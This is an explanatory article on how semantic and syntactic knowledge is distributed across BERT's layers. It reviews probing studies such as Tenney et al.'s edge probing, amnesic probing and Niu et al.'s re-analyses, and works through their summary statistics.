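# Where transformers hold semantic knowledge: spread across layers or localised, and what depth adds

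## BERT's layers and the question of where meaning sits

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers, which share one design but each have their own learned weights. Text enters at the bottom as one vector (a list of numbers) per word, each layer revises the vectors, and a prediction comes out at the top. Trained transformers hold a good deal of knowledge about meaning, such as who did what to whom in a sentence, which words are near-synonyms, and which city is the capital of which country. That knowledge might sit in a few layers or run through the whole stack, and adding layers might change how it is distributed. Much of the early research on this concerns one model, BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of it.

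Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so it turns a text into vectors that represent it instead of writing a continuation. Each position can draw on the words on both sides of it. The base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (learned weights). The large version is both deeper and wider, with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

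BERT learns mainly by filling in blanks. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random, and the model has to predict the originals. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol and 10% with random pieces, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears in the ordinary text that people later use the model on. In a second task, the model predicts whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It had no labels for subjects, roles or synonyms, so whatever BERT holds about them is a by-product of predicting words and passages.

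Users normally fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on a labelled task. Studies of its layers often keep the weights frozen instead. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze them because further training could have changed the encoder's vectors to suit the test.

### One word's vector on its way through a layer

In the sentence "Mary pushed John", BERT's input vector for "pushed" is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the word piece, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. At this point the vector contains no information about Mary or John.

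The attention step changes that. Its design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The layer computes three shorter vectors from each word's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "pushed" by the key of every word in the passage, scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. The output for "pushed" is the weighted average of all the values. BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned projections, and combines the results.

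The layer then adds this output to the vector that came in, and normalises the sum (it rescales the numbers to a standard range). Next comes a feed-forward network, which widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and narrows it again. This network treats each position separately, so it can rework what attention brought in but cannot fetch anything more from other words. The layer adds the network's output too, and normalises again. With $x_i$ for the incoming vector of word $i$, $X$ for all the incoming vectors and LN for normalisation:

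$$a_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(x_i, X)\big), \qquad x_i' = \mathrm{LN}\big(a_i + \mathrm{FFN}(a_i)\big)$$

The vector $x_i'$ goes to the next layer.

Each layer makes two additions to the vector instead of replacing it, so information present after layer 3 can still be there after layer 10, unless a layer in between cancels it. If each layer replaced the vector, it would have to rebuild everything that later layers need. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) describes how the additions in a translation model carry the original word forward past the attention step, so each position keeps much of the information about its own word. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found features that earlier layers write to small subspaces of the running vector and later layers read. But BERT's vector is not a simple running total, because BERT normalises it after each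 addition, which rescales the older contributions along with the new one, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of the attention step, including the residual addition and normalisation, into a part that comes from the word's own vector and a part that comes from the other words, and compared the lengths of the two. In BERT-base the other words supplied 18.8% on average, with single cases from 1.3% to 61.3%. Based on attention weights alone, the figure would have been 97%. The average was lower in BERT-large, at 15%, and higher in a very small BERT, at 37%. The measurement leaves out the feed-forward network, and a short vector can still carry decisive information. Even so, a word's vector seems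 to take in only a modest amount of context at each layer, so it would be no surprise if a property that depends on context built up over many layers.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Semantic knowledge" covers several things, and they need not have the same location.

Syntax is the usual contrast to semantics. Mary is the grammatical subject of "Mary pushed John" and John is the subject of "John was pushed by Mary", but Mary is the pusher in both. Who pushed whom is a sentence-level semantic relation, meaning that it holds between parts of a particular sentence. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) assembled a set of tests that covers several such relations. One test is to identify the role (pusher or pushed), and another is to identify finer attributes, such as whether the pusher is aware of pushing. Others are to decide whether "Obama" and "the former president"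 refer to the same person, or whether a sentence about a burst and water pressure presents one as the cause of the other.

Lexical relations hold between words or concepts apart from any one sentence. For example, a dog is an animal, and "big" and "large" are near-synonyms. Stored facts are about particular things in the world, such as Paris being the capital of France. The border between the two is not sharp. Researchers usually test for stored facts by giving BERT a sentence with a blank. Rogers and colleagues report that, for some types of fact, BERT without fine-tuning competes with methods that rely on knowledge bases. They add that part of this success comes from stereotyped associations, such as predicting that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian even when that is wrong.

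BERT's layers have to compute sentence-level relations, such as who pushed whom, anew for each sentence. The fact that dogs are animals has to come from the weights, because a sentence about a dog need not mention it. A result about one of these kinds of knowledge is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on location comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a frozen model's internal vectors to predict some property. In the tests of Tenney and colleagues, a probe for semantic roles receives only the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" and has to output Mary's role. Any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must have entered those two vectors inside the encoder.

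A high probe score can still mislead because some of it may come from the words alone. "Mary" is more likely than "the door" to be the one pushing in any sentence, so careful studies compare the result with that of a probe given only the input vectors. The probe may also have memorised its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check for this, in which experimenters give each word a random label and measure how well the same probe learns the labels. Non-linear probes often learn them rather well.

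The deeper problem, Belinkov explains, is that the model and the probe are trained separately. The probe's success shows that the property can be read from the vectors, but not whether the model uses that information in its later computation.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT-base's vectors can contain information that the model apparently does not use to predict words. They trained linear probes on the vectors, removed the directions those probes relied on, and checked whether BERT could still predict words. Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, against about 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet after the phrase-start and phrase-end information was removed, word-prediction accuracy was 94.2% and 94.3%, compared with 94.0% before. (With the words masked, as in training, accuracy fell by about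 one point.) Removing fine-grained parts of speech, by contrast, reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the harm from removal, though six is a small sample.

To erase parts of speech, the original method removed 585 of the 768 directions in BERT's representation space, but removing 585 random directions was enough to cut accuracy to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the work with two more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing 45 directions lowered accuracy to 65% with one method and 71% with the other, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the original figure overstated how much.

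The new study could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Excessive removal is a poor explanation for the original result anyway, since it would have lowered accuracy, and accuracy did not fall. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. A finding that BERT does not use some information therefore applies only from the tested layer onward.

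### Why no layer can add information about the sentence

People often write that a property "emerges" at some layer. Taken literally, this cannot be right. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rest the argument on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can lose information but never create it. Let $S$ be the sentence, $T$ the property of interest (say, a word's grammatical role) and $I(T;S)$ the mutual information, meaning how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else, so the vectors cannot be more informative about $T$ than the sentence is. Each layer is likewise a fixed function of the one below. With $H^{(\ell)}$ for all the vectors after layer $\ell$, it follows that

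$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;H^{(1)}) \;\ge\; I(T;H^{(2)}) \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; I(T;H^{(L)})$$

Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that nothing gets lost either. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, which is plausible when there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In that case one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information as the sentence. Even a single word's vector would do, once attention has mixed in the context. (The input vector for "pushed" is different, because Mary and John have yet to reach it.)

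The result seems to seriously undermine probing, and its authors partly intend that. But mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which contain the enemy's plans in full but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to what a limited class of predictors can extract, so processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that transforming the input creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. So when a property "emerges" at layer 8, the defensible reading is that it has become easier to extract there.

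Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how much the information in a representation can differ from what a probe can extract. They trained strong probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, on a multilingual BERT and on fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors are never less informative than fastText's. Yet in six of the languages the probes extracted no more information from BERT, and in Turkish they extracted 4% less. Finite probes with finite training data measure how easily information can be extracted, even if they were designed to measure how much is present.

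This also matters for an old dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, which is right for estimating total information. But total information doesn't help compare layers, because under their assumption it is the same at every layer above the input. A weaker probe is more useful for that comparison, as long as readers remember that the results depend on the probe.

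The theorem takes the weights as given, so it does not limit which layers supply stored knowledge or how much those layers can hold. An unlimited observer could complete "The capital of France is ..." without help, but a real network has to get "Paris" from its weights.

### The question, and three ways to read it

Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that syntactic information is concentrated in a few of BERT's layers, while semantic information is spread across nearly all of them. Rogers and colleagues found this unsurprising, since meaning permeates all language. The finding led them to ask "what stacking more Transformer layers in BERT actually achieves" for the spread of semantic knowledge, and whether the result is beneficial.

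The question can be about where a semantic property is readable, which researchers test with probes at each layer. It can also be about which layers the model relies on when it makes a prediction, which they test by removing or altering something and watching the output. The phrase boundaries in BERT show that the answers can differ. A property might be readable in twenty layers because one layer computed it and the residual connections carried it forward. Its spread would then be weak evidence of how many layers helped compute it.

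"Beneficial" raises a third question, about capacity, which is whether a model with more layers can do more with meaning than a shallower one. Rogers and colleagues suggest that it might, because the lowest layers stay close to the input words and the highest specialise in the training task, so a deeper model should have more room in between for information that belongs to neither. Mapping where information can be read inside one trained model cannot confirm this conjecture. The direct test is to train models of different depths and compare them.

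Capacity consists of how much a model can store and how many steps of computation it can carry out on what it has stored. In an example from the survey, BERT can supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it fails to infer that houses are bigger than people. BERT has stored both facts but doesn't carry out the step that combines them.

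## Measuring BERT-large layer by layer

The claim that semantic information is spread across nearly all of BERT's layers comes from a 2019 study of the 24-layer BERT-large by Tenney and colleagues. They trained probes for eight linguistic tasks and estimated in two ways which layers supplied the information for each task.

### Eight labelling tasks

The tasks come from an earlier study by Tenney and colleagues, who named the method edge probing. Traditional language software analysed a sentence in stages, such as tagging parts of speech, parsing, and working out who did what to whom. Each stage produced a structure over the whole sentence, such as a parse tree. Edge probing splits these structures into small questions, and for each one the probe receives one or two spans of words and outputs a label.

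| Task | Spans and sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" in "it is a global brand" | noun |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" in the same sentence | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | subject |
| Entities | "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" | organisation |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | agent (the pusher) |
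| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" in the Disney sentence | same thing |
| Proto-roles | "endorsed" and "It" in "It endorsed the White House strategy" | aware, existed afterwards, and others |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure" in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | cause and effect |

The first three tasks are syntactic, and the rest depend on meaning to different degrees. Among semantic roles, core ones such as pusher and pushed follow the grammar closely, while others, such as purpose or cause, depend more on meaning. Proto-roles describe the same participants in finer detail, and several can apply at once. Five of the tasks use OntoNotes, a large corpus with several kinds of annotation. Dependencies, proto-roles and relations each have their own dataset.

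The probe receives each span as input and only has to label it. For example, it labels "is a global brand" as a verb phrase but doesn't have to detect that those four words form a phrase, so its scores are not comparable with those of a full parser.

The probe first transforms each word's vector with a learned projection. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors within each of the two spans, joins the averages end to end and feeds the result to a small two-layer network, which outputs a separate probability for each label.

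The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the correct labels that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, a probe that finds every correct label but is wrong half the time scores 67.

### Mixing weights and their centre of gravity

A probe of BERT-large can use 25 vectors for each word piece, made up of the input vector (layer 0) and the outputs of layers 1 to 24. In the edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues, probes did worse with the top layer joined to the input vector than with a mixture of all the layers. They scored 80.1 rather than 87.0 on constituent labelling, and 88.2 rather than 92.3 on semantic roles. Some of what BERT-large computes about a sentence is evidently easier to read from the middle layers than from the top.

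The mixture is a weighted sum. For word piece $i$, with $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for its vector after layer $\ell$ and $L = 24$,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s^{(\ell)} = \frac{e^{a^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a^{(k)}}}$$

The numbers $a^{(\ell)}$ are free parameters, and the formula on the right turns them into positive mixing weights that sum to one. The factor $\gamma$ rescales the result. Each task has its own $\gamma$ and its own weights, which training sets together with the rest of the probe. Tenney and colleagues read a high weight as evidence that the layer holds more information for the task. They summarise the 25 weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number:

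$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

This number is easy to misread. Suppose a probe draws on every layer equally, so that each weight is 1/25. Then

$$E_s[\ell] = \frac{0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 24}{25} = \frac{300}{25} = 12$$

The centre of gravity is 12, although nothing is located at layer 12. A probe that used only layer 12 would have the same centre of gravity, and so would one that split its weight equally between layers 0 and 24.

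To tell such cases apart one needs a measure of how uneven the weights are. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\big(25 \, s^{(\ell)}\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 for equal weights and $\log 25$, about 3.2, when a single layer has all the weight. The split between layers 0 and 24 gives about 2.5. The same split between two neighbouring layers would give the same value, so the divergence complements the centre of gravity but doesn't replace it.

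### What one more layer adds

Mixing weights come from a probe that uses all the layers at once, so they don't show how early in the stack a label becomes predictable. A probe on a single layer doesn't show this either, because the useful information may be split between layers, and a later layer may have lost information that an earlier one contained.

Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of cumulative probes for each task. The first, $P^{(0)}$, receives only the input vectors. $P^{(1)}$ mixes layers 0 and 1, $P^{(2)}$ mixes layers 0 to 2, and so on up to $P^{(24)}$. The differential score is the gain from one more layer:

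$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Take a toy model with four layers whose cumulative probes score 60, 70, 74, 77 and 79 at layers 0 to 4. The gains are 10, 4, 3 and 2, and

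$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2}{10 + 4 + 3 + 2} = \frac{35}{19} \approx 1.8$$

So 1.8 is roughly the layer at which the average example becomes predictable, counting only examples that need context. The calculation excludes the 60 points from the input vectors, so a task that is nearly solvable from the words alone can have the same expected layer as one that depends almost entirely on context.

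The expected layer can also be calculated by adding up how far the score at each layer below the top is from the final score, then dividing by the total gain. In the toy model, these distances are 19, 9, 5 and 2, which add up to 35. Dividing by the total gain of 19 gives 35/19 again. The expected layer is therefore large when the score approaches its final value slowly.

The expected layer is also sensitive to small gains near the top. If the toy model had 24 layers, stayed at 79 through layer 23 and reached 80 at layer 24, that one extra point out of 20 would raise the expected layer by more than 1, to 59/20, or nearly 3.

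We can also compute the divergence from uniform for the gains, after rescaling them to sum to one. For the toy gains it is 0.19. It would be 0 if all four layers had equal gains and 1.39 if only one layer had a gain. The toy gains are therefore fairly spread out, even though layer 1 supplies more than half of the total.

Giving a probe another layer sometimes lowers its score, even though a perfect probe could avoid this by giving the layer no weight. BERT-large's scores dip in the last one or two layers for some tasks. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probe relies on distracting features of the extra layer that happen to fit the training examples. The gain from adding a layer therefore depends on the probe as well as on the layer.

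### Concentrated syntax and spread-out relations

The table below shows the summary statistics for BERT-large alongside F1 scores from the earlier edge-probing study. That study tested the same model at the two end points of the series, using the input vectors alone and the mixture of all layers.

| Task | F1, input vectors only | F1, all layers | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
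| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 79.6 | 85.8 | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 9.40 | 12.83 |

The paper is best known for the order of its tasks by expected layer: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, then coreference. This is roughly the order of stages in traditional language software. Entities come before dependencies, though the paper's abstract puts them after parsing. The centres of gravity follow the order more loosely, with dependencies slightly above semantic roles. Later studies dispute how much the order means, partly because a task's expected layer shifts with how much context its examples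 need, according to *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021).

Tenney and colleagues also found that for syntactic tasks, both the weights and the gains tend to cluster in a few layers, so they diverge strongly from a uniform distribution. For relations and proto-roles, the weights are close to equal, and the score on examples that need context improves gradually across nearly all the layers.

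The centre of gravity does not show whether a task's weights are concentrated on a few layers or spread across many. Parts of speech have a value of 11.68 and proto-roles 12.72, about one layer apart, but the part-of-speech weights are concentrated on a few layers, while the proto-role weights are almost flat. Flat weights produce a value near 12 whatever the task. The low values for proto-roles and relations mean that no region of the network stands out. Taken alone, these values would appear to place both tasks lower in BERT-large than constituents, contradicting the claimed order.

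If all 24 layers gave equal gains, the expected layer would be 12.5. Relations (9.40) and proto-roles (9.93) fall below that, so their gains still lean towards the early layers, though much less than the gains for parts of speech.

Entities fit neither pattern, because many entity labels are settled at layer 1 but small gains continue over many later layers, and the weights concentrate only weakly in the higher layers. The input vectors already give an F1 of 91.8, presumably because many names belong to one type wherever they appear. The later gains may come from finer distinctions, such as whether a place name refers to the place or to an organisation.

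The evidence for gradual gains is stronger for relations than for proto-roles. Relations improve by 26.2 points between the input vectors and the full mixture, an average of about 1.1 per layer, while proto-roles improve by only 6.2 points, or about 0.25 per layer. The edge-probing study by Tenney and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way for a proto-role score. Some of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, because successive probes use the same test examples. Even so, a single layer's gain on proto-roles is too small to interpret, and the total gain is more reliable.

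### Why gains come early and weights late

The two measurements seem to give different locations. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights peak between layers 9 and 20. The early peak may be narrower than that range suggests. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) read the plotted gains as highest in the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight.

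Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow cues, which are enough to guess many examples, though hard ones may need the higher layers. The earlier edge-probing study had tested such cues on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. The researchers left out ELMo's context-reading layers and gave the probe only the input vectors of the target words and of one neighbour on each side. On average over the tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between using the target words' input vectors alone and using the full model. Two neighbours on each side closed 79%, and for constituents they matched the full model. BERT's first attention step can also bring in neighbours, so large gains at layer 1 are unsurprising.

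In the sentence about the burst, the word "caused" is almost enough to identify the relation. When Tenney and colleagues gave the input-only probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement from the full ELMo model. So a good part of BERT-large's 26-point gain on relations could come from spotting key words, with little analysis of how the two things are connected. For coreference, proto-roles and the semantic roles less tied to grammar, nearby words accounted for less of the improvement, which suggests that the rest depends on more distant parts of the sentence.

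Shortcuts explain the early gains but not the late weights. For those, it helps to consider what each measurement gives a layer credit for. Imagine 100 examples, of which 80 are predictable from layer 1 onwards and 20 only from layer 12 onwards. The cumulative probes gain 80 points at layer 1 and 20 at layer 12, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 80 + 12 \cdot 20}{100} = 3.2$$

However, layer 1 may add little to a probe that can use all the layers. If the residual connections carry the information for the 80 easy examples forward, layer 12 is enough to predict all 100, and training will push the weight to layer 12 or somewhat above it. The gain is therefore recorded at the first layer that makes an example predictable, even when training puts more weight on later layers because they are more useful when all the layers are available.

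The measurements on BERT-large fit this account. Tenney and colleagues observed that the highest weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improve the score, particularly when the weights are highly concentrated. Part-of-speech tagging can have an expected layer of 3.4 and a centre of gravity of 11.7 because most tags are easy to read from the early layers, while the middle layers are the best place to read all of them.

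Near-equal weights are weaker evidence than gains that relations and proto-roles are spread across layers. They could mean that every layer contributes something different, or that the layers contain much the same information, so it hardly matters which of them the probe uses. Some of the similarity may also remain from before training, because the weights start out equal in the usual implementation and the relation and proto-role datasets have fewer than 10,000 training examples each, compared with more than 100,000 for each of the other tasks.

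If adding layer 18 improves the probe's score, the probe can extract something from layer 18 that it could not extract from layers 0 to 17 combined. Information that layer 5 computed and the residual connections only copied upward would produce no gain at layer 18, unless layer 18 made it easier to extract. For relations, where the gains are large enough to take seriously, this is reasonable evidence that many layers make the label easier to read. It does not show whether BERT uses this information when it predicts words.

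### "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs"

Scores averaged over a dataset reveal little about how predictions for a single sentence change across layers. Tenney and colleagues also followed the cumulative probes' predictions through individual sentences from OntoNotes, which has annotations for five of the eight tasks. They used the 12-layer BERT-base for this, so the layer numbers below are not comparable with those in the table. They chose ambiguous sentences because the labels for most words hardly change from layer to layer.

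One of the sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Here "smoked" means "beat", and "toronto" is a baseball team. From the lowest layers, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity (a city, state or country), which is reasonable for the word alone. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe settles on labelling "toronto" as the thing the verb acts on. The entity label then changes to organisation over layers 3 to 7, according to Tenney and colleagues' poster on the work.

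Here the network settles the role first and changes the entity label later, whereas traditional software would label the entity before assigning the role. The paper interprets this as a revision, in which the network corrects the entity type once it has resolved the role. That is plausible, since a city is rarely the object of "smoke". But the probes show only the order of events. The words "playoffs" and "hits" are also strong evidence for a team, and they could have changed the entity label without the role information. To show that the role caused the change, an experimenter would have to alter the role information in the lower layers and check whether the entity label still changed.

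The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical". "China Today" is a television network in this sentence, but "today" on its own looks like a date. The probes at first wrongly label "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role of agent, the one that did the blacking out, becomes a competing label only in layers 6 to 9. This time the changes follow the traditional order.

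Both sentences help explain why entity labelling has a long tail of small gains across layers. "Disney" is immediately recognisable as a company, while "toronto" needs evidence from later words in the sentence, and the probe's answer takes several layers to change. A dataset that contains both kinds of name will show a large gain at layer 1 and small gains over many later layers.

### Two explanations left open

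Tenney and colleagues offer two explanations for why semantic information is spread across so many layers. BERT may have difficulty representing the right abstraction for these tasks, so the probe has to combine partial information from many layers. Or semantic information may be inherently harder to localise, in which case even a model that represented relations very well would spread them out. They say further study is needed to decide between the two.

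The scores give the first explanation some support. Proto-roles and relations, the tasks with the flattest weights, also have the two lowest final scores of the eight. Proto-roles reach 85.8, barely six points above the score from the input vectors, and relations reach 82.4. Coreference scores much higher, at 91.4, and has the highest centre of gravity, 15.80. Equal weights cannot produce that value, so a task that depends on meaning can favour the upper layers when the model handles it well. However, three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in other ways, including dataset size and number of labels.

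The gains are averages over a whole dataset. If each relation became readable at a single layer, but that layer differed between sentences, the average score would climb just as gradually as if every relation took shape across the whole stack. Some variation of this kind is likely, because the relation dataset has nine types of relation and only some of its sentences contain a give-away word like "caused". The "toronto" label, which took about five of BERT-base's twelve layers to change, suggests that this variation isn't the whole explanation. But we can't tell from the published averages how much of BERT-large's gradual improvement comes from differences between sentences and how much from relations that build up over many layers.

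## Re-analyses that dispute the layer order

Later re-analyses found weaknesses in the study by Tenney and colleagues and in a second study that had seemed to give independent support to their layer order. In the second study, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed each layer of BERT-base separately and concluded that surface features sit at the bottom, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top.

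### Where the semantic tasks peak

Jawahar and colleagues used probes to classify whole sentences. Each probe took as input one layer's vector for the special symbol that BERT places before every passage. The table gives the best layer for each of the ten tasks.

| Task | Kind | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
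| Which word occurs | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
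| A word replaced at random | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Only one of the five semantic tasks peaks at layer 12. The other four peak between layers 6 and 9, as do all three syntactic tasks. For tense, the choice of best layer is nearly arbitrary, because accuracy varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

The task labels are also questionable. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and the number of the subject or object are arguably matters of grammar. Spotting a randomly replaced word depends more clearly on meaning, and scores on that task do peak at the top of the network. But this is only one task, and its best score is only 15 points above that of an untrained BERT.

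Niu and colleagues put a number on the mismatch with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and around 0 if they are unrelated. One ranking was the best layer of each task, and the other was its kind (surface 1, syntactic 2, semantic 3). The ten tasks form 45 pairs, of which 31 combine different kinds and 40 have different best layers. The rankings agree on 24 pairs and disagree on 3, so

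$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \cdot 40}} \approx 0.596$$

However, 16 of the 24 agreements involve a surface task. Without the two surface tasks, 15 pairs combine a syntactic and a semantic task. The semantic task peaks higher in 8 of them, lower in 3 and at the same layer in 4. Of the 28 remaining pairs, 23 have different best layers, which gives

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 3}{\sqrt{15 \cdot 23}} \approx 0.269$$

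With eight tasks, a value this low could easily be due to chance. Surface features appear in lower layers than the rest, but these data hardly separate syntax from semantics.

### The trouble with averaging layer numbers

Niu and colleagues tested how well each summary statistic follows the pipeline order of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relations. The centre of gravity follows it weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), while the expected layer follows it closely (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

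The weak result is largely due to two tasks, proto-roles and relations, whose nearly flat mixing weights keep the centre of gravity near layer 12. Without them, the published values for the other six tasks give a correlation of about 0.87.

The strong result has a different problem, which is that tasks later in the order also have gains spread more evenly over the layers. The correlation between the order and the gains' divergence from uniform is −0.869. An even spread raises the expected layer by itself. If one task makes its whole gain at layer 3 and another gains equally at each of the 24 layers, their expected layers are 3 and 12.5. This difference doesn't show that BERT handles the second task later, because that task starts improving at layer 1 and nothing special happens around layer 12.

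Niu and colleagues call the expected layer a "layer torque" because gains at higher layers affect it more. They consider it uninterpretable for coreference, proto-roles and relations, which they think cannot be localised at all. This is too strong for coreference, whose mixing weights favour the upper layers.

They also object to averaging layer numbers. Layer numbers are ordinal, so layer 8 comes after layer 4 but is not necessarily twice as far along in the processing. Instead, they ranked the 24 layers by gain and computed a Kendall coefficient that is high when gains shrink steadily towards the top. The coefficient falls from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations. Its correlation with the pipeline order is −0.793 (p = 0.02), so some of the order remains without averaging.

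Niu and colleagues point out that this correlation (−0.79) is weaker than the one for evenness (−0.87), but with only eight tasks the difference is too small to mean much. They also had to read the ranks off plots without numbers. They conclude that the case for a pipeline is inconclusive and that the data fit equally well with parallel "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information running through all the layers, "with the semantic information being more evenly dispersed".

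### GridLoc

The mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues are the same for every sentence in a dataset, so they cannot show whether the useful layers differ between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, that sets the weights for each sentence separately. In each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the sentence's vectors and gives every word position $t$ a weight $\alpha_t^{(\ell)}$. A second set of weights, $\beta^{(\ell)}$, then combines the layers:

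$$\hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t \alpha_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_\ell \beta^{(\ell)} \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

A classifier predicts the label from $\tilde{h}$. The layer weights $\beta$ serve as the mixing weights, and the position weights $\alpha$ show which words the probe relies on.

The researchers ran GridLoc on BERT-base with the same ten sentence tasks, using 20 random seeds and recording the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data. Over these 600 measurements per task, τ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them, the same drop as before. The measurements all come from one BERT and ten tasks, so they are far from 600 independent pieces of evidence.

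The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks and 2.4 layers for tense. The variation also depended on the seed. For swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a group of sentences that relied mostly on layer 12.

BERT's weights were identical in both runs, so the difference between seeds must come from the probe. If several layers carry the same information, the random seed can determine which of them the probe uses. This makes the probe's layer weights a poor guide to where BERT holds information, but it doesn't show that BERT's layers have no order.

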